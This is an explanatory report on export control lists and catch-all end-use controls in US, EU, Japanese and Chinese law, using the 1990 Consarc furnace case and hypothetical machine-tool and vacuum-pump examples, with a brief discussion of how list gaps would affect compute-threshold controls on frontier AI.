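# Catch-all end-use controls and "specially designed" clauses in export control, and their use for defining frontier AI

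## How export control lists work and where they leave gaps

Export controls are laws that stop companies from sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad without an export licence, a government permit for a stated shipment or series of shipments. Governments use these controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from states and groups they distrust. Each government publishes a control list of what needs a licence. Export law calls the things on the list "items", a term that covers machines, computer programs and know-how such as blueprints and operating manuals.

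Governments restricted exports in wartime long before they did so in peace. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) traces the American peacetime system to the Export Control Act of 1949, which Congress still regarded as temporary. In the same year, the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee in Paris that coordinated their efforts to deny strategic technology to the Soviet bloc.

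Tanks and howitzers are easy to list because almost nobody wants them for civil purposes. Dual-use items are harder. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, defines them as items with both civil and military uses. A European Parliament note on the same law also includes items that may contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A milling machine that shapes turbine blades for airliners can also shape parts for a missile engine without modification.

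In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The department has nine days to act on an application or pass it to other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) reports that about 13.7% of American exports by value in 2019 were on the Commerce Department's list, but only 0.4%, worth $6.3 billion, needed a licence, because the same item may need one for some countries and not for others. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for physical goods that year and refused just over 1%. That rate probably understates the system's effect, because exporters who can foresee a refusal tend not to apply. Those who ship without a required licence risk up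 to 20 years in prison for each criminal violation.

### Where the lists come from

Most entries on national lists originate in one of four informal groups of supplier states, known as regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded in 1975, coordinates exports of civilian nuclear material and related equipment. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) restrict transfers that would help a country build a missile able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The Australia Group (1985) covers chemical and biological weapons, and its lists include agents, precursor chemicals and production equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, was approved in 1996 and covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods and technologies. Membership is voluntary in all four, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Wassenaar members, unlike those of CoCom, cannot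 block one another's exports.

A regime's list has no legal force until a member writes it into its own law. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) uses letters in the margin to show which regime an entry comes from. Hot isostatic presses, which squeeze parts under heat and gas pressure, are marked with the letters of three regimes.

Copying the regimes' lists into EU law takes time. The EU's latest update took effect on 15 November 2025, according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names the regime documents behind the update, which date from March 2024 (missiles), July 2024 (nuclear) and December 2024 (Wassenaar), so the delay ranged from eleven to twenty months. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*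 (2025) records that members had revised their lists again by the end of their next plenary in Vienna, on 4 December 2025, which meant the EU text was already out of date.

### How an entry is built

List entries mostly rely on parameters, which are measurable properties, such as range, purity or processing power, that determine whether an item needs a licence. For example, entry 2B001 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the American list, covers machine tools for removing or cutting metal, ceramics or composites. Part of the entry applies to milling machines that can coordinate five or more axes of movement at once, if they are precise enough. The British list has the same entry with the same figures because both lists take it from Wassenaar.

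The entry defines "precise enough" by unidirectional positioning repeatability, which is roughly how much the machine's stopping point varies when it returns repeatedly to the same point from the same direction. A machine is covered if at least one axis is at or below the limit for its length of travel. The limit is 0.9 micrometres (about a hundredth of the thickness of a human hair) for travel under one metre, 1.4 micrometres for one to four metres, and 6.0 micrometres for four metres or more.

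The technical notes specify how a builder may calculate the figure for a machine model: by selecting five machines, testing each axis under a named international standard, and averaging the results. Some machines are exempt, such as those that can only make crankshafts or dental prostheses.

Control lists are useful in practice because two engineers working separately should reach the same conclusion about whether a machine is controlled, without knowing who wants to buy it.

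### Measurement, design and use

An export control rule can require a licence based on whether the item meets a numerical threshold, what its maker designed it for, or what the buyer will use it for. These three kinds of rule depend on different evidence, which different people hold.

The evidence for a measurement is a test report or data sheet. The manufacturer usually has it first, but anyone with the machine and the right instruments can repeat the test, so a government does not have to rely on the manufacturer's results.

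Design clauses usually apply to items "specially designed" for a listed purpose or product. Whether an item meets that test depends on how it was developed, which is documented in the maker's drawings, development contracts, internal memos and early sales brochures. A customs officer may learn little from examining the item, and a reseller may know no more. Once it is settled whether the item was specially designed, the answer does not change with the customer. The same wording is also used to exclude items from control. For example, 2B001 excludes certain lathes specially designed for producing contact lenses.

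End use depends on what someone else will do with an item. The buyer knows the most about this and has the most reason to lie. An exporter sees an order, a delivery address and perhaps a signed assurance, while a government may have intelligence that it cannot share. The EU rules published on EUR-Lex require exporters to keep records of the end use and end user only "when known". BIS tries to fill some of the gap with checks before licensing and after delivery, but in 2021 it had export control officers in only seven foreign countries.

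Catch-all controls cover items that the lists leave out. They require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user, and they apply when the exporter knows or suspects that the item is meant for such a use or user, or when the government has said so. In the EU, the uses include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. American law is similar. Unlisted goods under the Commerce Department's authority are classified as EAR99, and most can be exported without a licence, but an export for a weapons programme needs one, which BIS can refuse.

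### One machine tool, four gaps

Suppose a control list has a single entry, which covers five-axis milling machines with a repeatability of 0.9 micrometres or better. A manufacturer sells a machine called the Alder 80 that achieves 0.8, so exporting it requires a licence. A foreign missile plant wants to buy an Alder 80 and cannot get it.

The manufacturer also offers the Alder 100, which is identical except that it achieves only 1.0 micrometre, just short of the threshold. It needs no licence, and for many missile parts the difference will not matter. Drafters of the actual American and British lists anticipated this with a note that when an unlisted model comes within 0.7 micrometres of the threshold, its builder should reaffirm the figure every eighteen months. This guards against machines that perform better than their data sheets indicate, but a model whose accurate figure falls just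 short of the threshold stays outside the entry.

The eCFR text also includes entry 2B201, which covers nearly all five-axis milling machines regardless of accuracy, except some long and rather imprecise ones. The Alder 100 example uses an imaginary list because the machine would not escape control so easily under the real one. Entry 2B201 closes the gap, but it also brings a great many ordinary machines into the licensing system.

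A "specially designed" clause would not close this gap, because the Alder 100 is a general-purpose mill that its maker did not design for missiles. A harmless sale differs from a dangerous one only in its destination, so a catch-all control is needed.

**An unlisted substitute.** Suppose the plant buys three-axis mills instead of five-axis ones. A skilled machinist can cut many complex parts on them by turning the workpiece by hand between cuts, though the work is slower and wastes more metal. Again, the machine's design gives no grounds for control, so the suitable control is a catch-all based on end use.

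Neither kind of clause, however, covers a substitute that comes from a country outside the regimes. Officials call the supply of such substitutes foreign availability, and Congress has told the government to consider it since 1969. The Bureau of Industry and Security examined foreign availability, among other factors, when it assessed the controls on milling and grinding machines.

The plant already owns an old Alder 80, bought years ago through a middleman, and needs to replace its worn-out spindle. The entry's numerical thresholds cannot apply to a spindle, which on its own has neither five axes nor a positioning repeatability. If the entry had a design clause covering "specially designed components", a spindle made only for the Alder 80 would need a licence whoever ordered it, and nobody would have to find out what the customer was planning.

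The real lists cover specially designed components unevenly. The entry for hot isostatic presses includes them, while 2B001 covers only whole machines, and nearby entries cover a few of their parts, such as tilting spindles. Parts that fit many machines are the difficult cases. A standard bearing may fit the Alder 80 and a hundred harmless machines, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a bearing counts as "specially designed" for the Alder. A catch-all may again be the only way to control it.

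Some years later another firm starts selling a product that did not exist when the list was written, a printer that builds metal parts layer by layer. The real entry 2B001 covers machines that remove material. A printer adds material, so a pure printer would fall outside that wording however precise it was. Governments eventually update their lists. The December 2025 edition of the British list has an entry, 2B510, for metal printers with certain monitoring and feedback systems, and it has no regime letter beside it. The EU's November 2025 update likewise created a "500" series for emerging technologies on which the regimes had not agreed, which Hogan Lovells describes as a first for the EU list.

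Until the list is amended, a design clause can cover part of the gap if it specifies a purpose and leaves the type of machine open. Entry 2B117 works roughly like this. It sets no numerical thresholds and covers equipment "designed or modified" for certain steps in making composite rocket nozzles, so a new machine designed for those steps would need a licence immediately. A general-purpose metal printer would not, even if it made excellent nozzles. To control the printer, the government would need a catch-all and some knowledge of the buyer.

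Writing controls for products that do not yet exist is hard, even when a legislature orders it. In 2018 Congress told the executive branch to identify "emerging" technologies that mattered to national security, and BIS asked for comments on fourteen broad categories, from robotics to artificial intelligence. Industry groups pressed for narrow controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, the process had produced controls on only a handful of specific items by mid-2021. One of these used a design clause to cover software "specially designed" to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery.

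### The same gaps in artificial intelligence

For AI, the obvious parameter for a control list is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A government might want to hold back the model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and, together with the architecture, make up a working model. If governments agreed to reserve all development above a training compute threshold for an international consortium, a developer could still stop a training run just short of the threshold, find a method that gets the same ability from less compute, supply components to someone else's forbidden project, or invent a kind of system that the negotiators had never considered.

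## Catch-all controls: origin and elements

In July 1990 the US government stopped Consarc, a New Jersey furnace maker, from shipping an order to Iraq. Milhollin (1990) described the case to a House subcommittee two months later in *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*. He directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which pressed for stricter controls. He was therefore a committed opponent of the Commerce Department, which he criticized, but press reports of the time support the main facts.

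The most worrying item was a skull furnace, which melts metal in a cooled crucible. A solid crust of the same metal (the "skull") lines the walls and keeps the melt pure. It can melt titanium for missile nose cones, and Milhollin thought it might also melt plutonium and uranium for bomb cores. By his count Iraq had ordered four furnaces (two of them from Consarc's British subsidiary), which together would have made a better production line than the ones at American nuclear weapons laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bars Sale of Furnaces to Iraq, Citing Arms Use* (1990) puts the number at three, and JTA's *White House, Fearing Intentions, Blocks Sale of Furnaces to Iraq* puts it at five, worth about $13 million.

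Iraq said it wanted the furnaces to make artificial limbs for veterans of its war with Iran. Surgeons do use titanium implants, and Consarc's president, Raymond Roberts, told JTA that the equipment suited the stated purpose. Milhollin answered that the four furnaces together far exceeded what a limb factory would need.

### Why the list did not stop the furnaces

In 1989, Consarc told the Commerce Department that it planned to sell Iraq a furnace that could help a nuclear programme. The department replied that the company did not need a licence, which Milhollin believed was a mistake even under the list at the time. On 1 July 1990, CoCom dropped thirty categories of equipment from its list, including skull furnaces, and the United States did the same. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, developing countries could now buy sophisticated skull furnaces from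 American firms without a licence for the first time.

By then other parts of the government had noticed the sale. The State Department contacted the Customs Service in June, and Customs put a twenty-day hold on the shipment. Defence officials and a group of Republican senators objected. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Ex-Officials Assail U.S. Policy on Past Technology Sales to Iraq* reports that Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, later said the crated furnaces were already on a loading dock in Baltimore when the Defense Department found out. The White House intervened around 19 July, and the Commerce Department sent Consarc a letter requiring it to apply for a licence.

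Because the furnaces were not on the list, the letter's only legal basis was section 778.3 of the export regulations of the time. That section required a licence for any commodity if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to make nuclear weapons. According to JTA, officials told Roberts that they did not object to the furnaces themselves and were unsure what Iraq meant to do with them.

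Milhollin did not consider this a success. To use section 778.3, the government had to declare in effect that Iraq was building atomic bombs, and he expected it to be more reluctant to say so about a friendlier country such as Pakistan or Israel. He also pointed out that officials knew about the furnaces only because Consarc had asked them about a licence. If Iraq had ordered another skull furnace from a different firm the following week, that firm would have had no reason to ask, and the government might never have heard of the order. Consarc had already received an enquiry from Romania about similar furnaces.

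His second objection applies to any scheme that uses a catch-all instead of a list. When an item is listed, every prospective sale to a restricted destination produces an application, so the government learns who wants to buy it. Without those applications, the government has to rely on intelligence or a conscientious seller to learn who wants an unlisted item.

The late decision also harmed the seller, Consarc, which had consulted the government before selling but lost the order after building the goods. Consarc later asked a federal court for a $66.5 million fraud judgment against Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Asks Court for Ruling Against Iraq*.

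### The Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative

The United States had had a catch-all for nuclear end uses since the early 1980s, but none for missiles or for chemical and biological weapons. If officials had feared only that Iraq would use the furnaces to make missile parts, the concern stressed in the first newspaper reports, section 778.3 would not have let them require a licence.

The government was already drafting tighter rules in the spring of 1990, before the furnaces became news. On 13 December, the White House press secretary announced the resulting Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (Fitzwater, 1990, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater*). It had three parts: worldwide controls on 50 chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons, a licence requirement for exports that might contribute to missiles or to chemical and biological weapons, and penalties for Americans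 who knowingly took part in missile or chemical weapons projects. Only the first part added items to a control list. The licence requirement extended the nuclear catch-all to other weapons, and the penalties applied to people's conduct, whatever goods were involved.

The White House (1991) announced the regulations on 7 March 1991, and they appeared in the Federal Register six days later. They covered chemicals, equipment and whole plants. They also covered work by Americans who knew, or had been told by the government, that it would assist a foreign weapons programme. The White House gave Saddam Hussein's chemical weapons and Scud missiles as the reason.

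Tamotsu Aoi, an export control adviser at the Japanese trading company Mitsui, instead attributes the initiative to the collapse of the Soviet Union and to fears about weapons technology from the former Soviet bloc (*Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*, 2016). The dates do not fit, because the Soviet Union dissolved a year after the announcement.

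In his talk *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), Brian Nilsson, a senior policy analyst at the Commerce Department, gave the department's view of the initiative as the counterpart of the decontrols that came with the end of the Cold War. The department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. As the lists shrank, the government wanted a way to stop the few sales of ordinary goods that mattered, and Iraq had shown that a weapons programme could run on low-level equipment. Nilsson conceded that the controls had at times burdened industry and government. He gave no count of the shipments they had stopped, so his talk is better evidence of what officials intended than of how well the controls worked.

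### The five elements

A catch-all must specify which items it covers, which end uses or end users it forbids, which destinations it applies to, what triggers it, and what the exporter must then do. Countries combine these elements differently, so two rules that lawyers call catch-alls may overlap little.

A catch-all control can usually apply to any item that the country's export law reaches. In the United States, these are items "subject to the EAR", the Bureau of Industry and Security's term for items within its jurisdiction. They include goods in the United States, American goods abroad and some foreign goods made with American parts or technology, but not most published technology and software. Unlisted items make up most American exports. Nilsson put their share at more than 95%, and the Congressional Research Service's figure for 2019 implies about 86% by value.

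Because the class of items is so wide, the other elements must limit the rule's scope. A rule may forbid exports for a particular end use, such as making nerve gas, or to a particular end user, such as a military intelligence service, whatever the goods are for. It may apply worldwide or only to named countries. The trigger is normally either the exporter's knowledge or a government notice, which in the United States may be an "is-informed" letter to a single company.

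A catch-all control usually imposes a licence requirement, which is milder than a ban. After the July 1990 letter, Consarc filed the formal application it had earlier been told to skip, and the government could in principle have approved it.

### Part 744 of the American regulations

The American catch-alls are in Part 744 of the EAR, where each section deals with a kind of end use or end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.1 General provisions* introduces the three on weapons of mass destruction, sections 744.2 to 744.4. These apply to any item subject to the EAR, but they cover different destinations.

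Section 744.2 requires a licence for goods that will be used in nuclear bombs, in nuclear work outside international inspection, or in certain sensitive activities, such as uranium enrichment, even where inspectors are present. It exempts a group of partner countries. Section 744.3 covers rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometres or more if the project is in a listed country, and applies more widely if the rocket or drone is meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.4 covers chemical and biological weapons and applies everywhere.

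Controls on conventional military use are narrower, because armies also buy ordinary goods such as boots and printers. In its December 2024 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* opens with a rule for Burma, Cambodia, China and a few other countries. The rule covers only items in a supplement to Part 744, which selects list entries that would otherwise need no licence for the country in question. It therefore excludes unlisted items and is a catch-all only in a loose sense. A broader version for Russia and Belarus covers every item subject to the EAR.

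The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item is even partly for a military-intelligence end use in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain embargoed countries. BIS added this control in January 2021 through its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, and used it in June 2026 to restrict two AI models.

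These sections all depend on an item crossing a border or changing hands, whereas Section 744.6 covers what people do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) explains that the section applies to assistance by "U.S. persons", a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR* adds that it applies to them "wherever located". An American engineer who repaired a German machine with German parts at a foreign missile plant would therefore need a licence. Congress extended the power behind the section in 2018 to cover support for foreign military intelligence services. The section is limited to weapons of mass destruction, their missiles,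 plants for chemical weapon precursors, and military intelligence, so it does not cover every foreign military project.

### Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 of the EU regulation

The European Union adopted its first common catch-all in 1994. Aoi traces it to the Gulf War, which had revealed that companies in Britain, Germany and France had helped to arm Iraq, and to governments' fear that in a single market, sensitive goods would leave through whichever member state had the weakest controls. The Union added a military end-use control in 2000. The present rules are in Regulation 2021/821, where the term for a licence is "authorisation".

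Article 4, the general catch-all, requires a licence to export dual-use items that are not on the EU list when the national authority tells the exporter that the items are or may be intended for one of three uses. The first is work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that can deliver them. The second is military use in a country under an arms embargo, which includes building the items into military goods or using them to make such goods. The third is use as parts for military goods already exported illegally from the EU.

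An exporter who learns of such a use from a source other than the authority must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An American exporter with the same knowledge needs a licence straight away. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion, so the trigger varies across the Union.

Article 5, new in 2021, applies the same method to cyber-surveillance items, such as tools for covertly extracting data from phones and networks. The forbidden uses are internal repression and serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war. Article 5 covers fewer items than Article 4 because its catch-all contains a design clause. It applies only to cyber-surveillance items, which the regulation defines as items specially designed for covert surveillance.

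Article 9 lets a member state create a national list of controlled items that are missing from the EU list, for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 for advanced chipmaking equipment. Article 10 lets other member states apply such a list once the European Commission has published it. If a Dutch list includes a machine, the German authority can require a licence for a German firm to export the same kind of machine, provided the authority tells the firm that the machine may be for a use of concern. The exporter's own knowledge of such a use does not trigger Article 10.

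| | EAR Part 744 | EU Regulation 2021/821 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | § 744.2: any item subject to the EAR; includes some civilian nuclear work; exempts partner countries | Article 4: any unlisted dual-use item |
| Missiles | § 744.3: any item subject to the EAR; range and country limits for some projects | Article 4: missiles able to deliver chemical, biological or nuclear weapons |
| Chemical and biological weapons | § 744.4: any item subject to the EAR, worldwide | Article 4: any unlisted dual-use item |
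| Conventional military use | § 744.21: named countries, for most of them only items in a supplement | Article 4: countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods |
| Military intelligence | § 744.22: any item subject to the EAR, named countries | No separate control |
| Repression and human rights | No direct counterpart in these sections | Article 5: unlisted cyber-surveillance items; Articles 9 and 10: national lists |
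| Help from people | § 744.6: support by U.S. persons, even without an item subject to the EAR | Article 8: technical assistance, mainly for listed items |
| Exporter knows of a forbidden use | Needs a licence | Articles 4 and 5: must notify the authority, which decides |
| Government tells the exporter | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

### The regimes and the Security Council

American officials wanted allies to copy the 1990 initiative, and the furnace case shows why. Two of the furnaces were in Scotland. Milhollin thought British officials could not legally have held them without the United Nations embargo that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, because most European members of CoCom controlled nothing beyond the CoCom list.

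The supplier regimes took another decade to adopt catch-alls. The Australia Group added one to its guidelines in June 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in September 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004. Each clause covers the kind of weapon its regime deals with. The Wassenaar Arrangement had a harder task because it deals with conventional arms, which many states buy lawfully. Its members agreed in December 2003 to require licences for unlisted dual-use items only where the destination is under a relevant arms embargo and the government has told the exporter of a possible military use. A member can meet that commitment without requiring exporters to act on their own knowledge. Like the regimes' lists, these commitments bind companies only through national law.

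United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, of 28 April 2004, binds states. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, mainly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Every state must effectively control the export, transit and re-export of materials related to such weapons, establish end-user controls, and set penalties for violations. According to Aoi, the EU's later controls on brokering and transit came from this resolution.

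It is less clear whether Resolution 1540 also obliges states to have a catch-all. The resolution does not use the term, and it defines "related materials" as those that treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists already cover. On that wording, a state with a good list and working end-user checks meets the resolution's requirements. The counterargument is that controls must be "effective", and a system that lets a known bomb-maker buy unlisted equipment is not effective. The committee that monitors the resolution records whether states have catch-all clauses, which encourages them to adopt one, but the text leaves the choice open. The resolution also does not require any control on conventional military use.

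### Japan and China

Japan introduced a limited catch-all in 1996 and a full one for weapons of mass destruction in 2002. The full one covers nearly all goods outside the main control list, except items such as food and timber. An exporter needs a licence if the trade ministry says so, or if the exporter's documents and dealings indicate a weapons use or a user involved in weapons work. For many years Japan exempted all exports to a group of trusted countries, and its control on conventional military use applied outside embargoed countries only if the ministry notified the exporter.

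A revision to Japan's rules that took effect on 9 October 2025 changed both points. Exporters to most countries outside the trusted group must now check for themselves whether the end use or end user involves conventional weapons, but only for certain goods with a higher risk of military use. The government specifies these goods in advance, much as the United States does in the supplement to section 744.21. The ministry can also require a licence for an export to a trusted country if it fears that someone will pass the goods on.

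Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, is more open-ended. It requires a licence for unlisted goods, technologies and services when the exporter knows or should know, or the authorities have told it, that the export may be used in weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, be used for terrorism, or endanger China's national security and interests. The article does not tie the national security and interests ground to any particular end use, end user or country.

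A Chinese exporter can therefore have much more trouble working out what the catch-all forbids than a firm reading section 744.4. A chemist can say what would help to make nerve gas, but what endangers the national interest depends on government policy, which may change without any change in the law. The breadth helps a government act quickly against a new technology, but it gives the exporter little to check before a notice arrives.

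### Blacklists and embargoes

Catch-alls often work alongside blacklists of named buyers, and Part 744 contains both. The contents page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) includes the Entity List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. A firm that sells to a company on the Entity List needs a licence for the items specified in that company's entry, even if the seller is certain that their use will be harmless. Under section 744.4, a sale to an unlisted buyer can also require a licence if the seller knows what the buyer is making.

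As Nilsson described it, exporters complained after 1991 that they could not tell which buyers worried the government, so officials began to name them, sometimes in letters to exporters and sometimes in published lists. Publishing a name saves every exporter from repeating the same investigation, but it also alerts the buyer, who can then set up a new company to avoid the controls. Partly for this reason, the Military End-User List is explicitly incomplete, and an exporter who finds no match there must still consider section 744.21. Under Japan's Foreign End User List, a seller to a listed organisation needs a licence unless the goods are clearly not for weapons.

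An embargo restricts all trade with a country, or a whole class of it, so the end use hardly matters. The Security Council's embargo of August 1990 would have stopped the Consarc furnaces even if Iraq had really wanted them for artificial hips. Article 4 of the EU regulation combines embargoes with end-use controls, since its military end-use control applies when the destination is under an arms embargo. Only embargoes imposed by the Council of the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council count. On a plain reading, that excludes European leaders' 1989 declaration against arms sales to China.

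### An unlisted pump

Vacuum pumps move uranium gas through the centrifuges that enrich it. Milhollin reported that American officials had seized vacuum pumps on their way to Iraq in 1989, and that such pumps were among the goods that came off the list the following July. Today entry 2B231 on the American and EU lists covers vacuum pumps with an inlet of at least 380 millimetres and a pumping speed of at least 15 cubic metres a second.

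Suppose a firm in Ohio makes a general-purpose pump, the Tarn 250, with a 250-millimetre inlet. No entry on the control list covers it. A trading company abroad orders 300 and says they are for freeze-drying coffee, though a coffee plant might need only ten. The destination is neither under embargo nor exempt under section 744.2, and the buyer is not on a blacklist. During the negotiations, the buyer's engineer emails to ask how long the seals would last in uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

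The pump is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. After the email, the firm knows enough for section 744.2 to apply, so it may not ship without a licence. If the firm applies for one, BIS will consult other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. Nilsson listed what they consider, including whether the item suits the stated use (three hundred pumps would be a poor match for a coffee plant), what it could add to a weapons programme, and the risk that the buyer will divert it.

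Without the email, the firm knows only that the order is strange. Nilsson's example of a warning sign was a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer, and an order of 300 pumps for coffee is nearly as odd. The firm could ask BIS, which might reply with a letter requiring a licence. If the buyer had instead ordered ten pumps from each of thirty suppliers, perhaps none of them would have had a reason to ask.

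Suppose the firm's German subsidiary makes the same pump with no American parts or technology and receives the same order. After the email, it must notify the German authority under Article 4, and the authority decides whether the sale needs a licence. If the authority has intelligence about the buyer, it can impose a licence requirement without waiting for a notification, even if the firm suspects nothing. If the only ground for suspicion is the unusual quantity ordered, the firm's duty depends on whether Germany has adopted the optional rule on suspicion. Article 5 does not apply because the pump is not a cyber-surveillance item, and Article 10 would apply only if a member state had put such pumps on its national list.

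The results change if the buyer is a tank factory. Under the opening rule of section 744.21, the Ohio firm could sell the pump to a tank factory in China without a licence, because the supplement covers only items on a control list. If the pump were for a Chinese military intelligence service, the firm would need a licence under section 744.22. The German firm would need a licence to sell to a tank factory in a country under an arms embargo, once the authority had told it so, but usually not to sell to a tank factory elsewhere.

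An American sales manager at the German subsidiary who knows that the pumps are for a nuclear weapons programme needs a licence from BIS under section 744.6 to arrange the sale, even though the pumps themselves are outside American jurisdiction. The eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* applies only to activities that other American licensing rules do not already cover. A German colleague handling the same order would be subject only to the EU rules.

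## What an exporter must know, suspect or be told

Most catch-all controls depend on what the seller knows, and the people who draft them have to decide how much knowledge is enough to require a licence. An Ohio pump maker, for example, may not need a licence for a sale at first, but it does need one once the customer's engineer has asked about uranium hexafluoride.

### From certainty to suspicion

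Actual knowledge is the hardest trigger for a government to prove. The pump maker has it if the buyer says outright that the pumps are for centrifuges. The EU's general catch-all, Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), comes close to this standard. An exporter must notify the authority when it is "aware" that unlisted items "are intended" for a forbidden use. Article 5, on surveillance tools, uses the phrase "aware, according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter should have looked into the buyer first. Article 4 lacks this phrase, although the regulation's preamble calls for exporters in general to screen their transactions.

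The American trigger is lower. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include both "positive knowledge" of a circumstance and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, dates this wording in the EAR to 1996. American foreign bribery law has had the same test since 1988, and there it matters most for companies that pay bribes through agents.

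The EAR does not define "high probability" as a percentage. Suppose the pump maker, after weighing the evidence, thinks there is a 90% chance that the pumps are for a centrifuge plant. That is knowledge under the EAR, though an EU exporter could argue that it was not yet aware. At 60%, it is debatable whether the firm has knowledge under the EAR, because a fact can be more likely than not without being highly probable. At 20%, the firm does not have knowledge on any ordinary reading, but it may well have grounds for suspicion.

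Reason to know falls between knowledge and suspicion. In ordinary legal usage, people have reason to know a fact if a sensible person with the same information would have worked it out, even if they did not. *Knowledge* (2024), a definition in the U.S. Treasury's rules on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, lists reason to know separately from actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability. The EAR treats "reason to know" as another name for knowledge, so on the text alone the exporter must still have been aware of something. A seller who carelessly missed what the engineer's question meant would therefore have a better defence under the EAR than under the Treasury's definition.

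The regulation lets EU member states require a licence if the exporter has "grounds for suspecting that those items are or may be intended" for a forbidden use, and some have chosen to do so. This sets a lower threshold than the main rule in Article 4 because the exporter need only suspect the forbidden use, and that use need only be possible.

Once the government has told an exporter that a sale needs a licence, the requirement applies whatever the exporter believes about the buyer.

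### Wilful blindness and red flags

The EAR definition of knowledge covers wilful blindness, in which a seller tries to defeat a knowledge test by taking care not to learn anything. It allows awareness to be inferred from "conscious disregard of facts known to a person" and from "willful avoidance of facts". BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the regulations, gives the example of a firm that tells its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy would not protect the firm, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

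A company knows things only through its employees, and the definition does not specify which employees count. Export Law Blog raised this problem when BIS charged Amplifier Research with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports. BIS's guidance warns that one employee's knowledge can make the whole firm liable. If the uranium email is in a junior engineer's inbox, the pump maker may already have knowledge in the legal sense, even if no manager has heard of it.

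How closely a seller must examine an order depends on red flags, BIS's term for abnormal circumstances that suggest an export may be going to a forbidden use, user or destination. Some involve the product, such as an order for 120-volt equipment from a country that runs on 220 volts. Others involve the customer's behaviour, such as offering cash for a very expensive machine that firms normally finance, turning down installation that is included in the price, or naming a freight forwarder as the final destination.

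If no red flags have come to the seller's attention, it may take the customer's word and has no general duty to check. If one has, the seller must ask about it and then look at all the information again. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should drop the sale or apply for a licence.

The guidance states that it does not change or interpret the EAR, so ignoring a red flag does not by itself break the law. But BIS may later use the ignored red flag as evidence that the firm had knowledge. A seller that made no inquiries about a harmless order has not violated the catch-all controls.

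The coffee company's order for 300 pumps is a red flag. Suppose the pump maker asks the buyer about it. If the buyer replies that it is equipping thirty plants and sends their addresses, and the pump maker checks them, the red flag is resolved. If the buyer replies that its customers are confidential, the pump maker still cannot explain the quantity, and shipping without a licence becomes dangerous.

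BIS listed 12 red flags in 2004 and now lists 29, although it has suspended the last one, on buyers owned by blacklisted companies, until November 2026. Most of the recent additions concern advanced chips, the machines that make them, or supercomputers. Some are close to rules because they leave the seller little to judge. For example, if a bridge or tunnel joins the customer's building to a factory that makes advanced chips, BIS treats the two buildings as one factory unless it has issued an opinion that the factory's technology is not advanced.

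### The failed reform of 2004

The vagueness of "high probability" is hardest on small firms, which may have no export lawyer. BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed instead that a firm would have knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would conclude that the fact was "more likely than not". The pump maker with a 60% estimate would then clearly have needed a licence, and so would a careless rival that had the same information but never thought about it.

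BIS maintained that this was only a clarification. In its experience, companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable, and a businessman who found worrying facts would either apply for a licence or give up the sale under either wording. It also offered firms a safe harbour from penalties if they reported their red flags to BIS before shipping, explained how they had resolved them, and waited for a reply. BIS expected to reply within 45 days in most cases.

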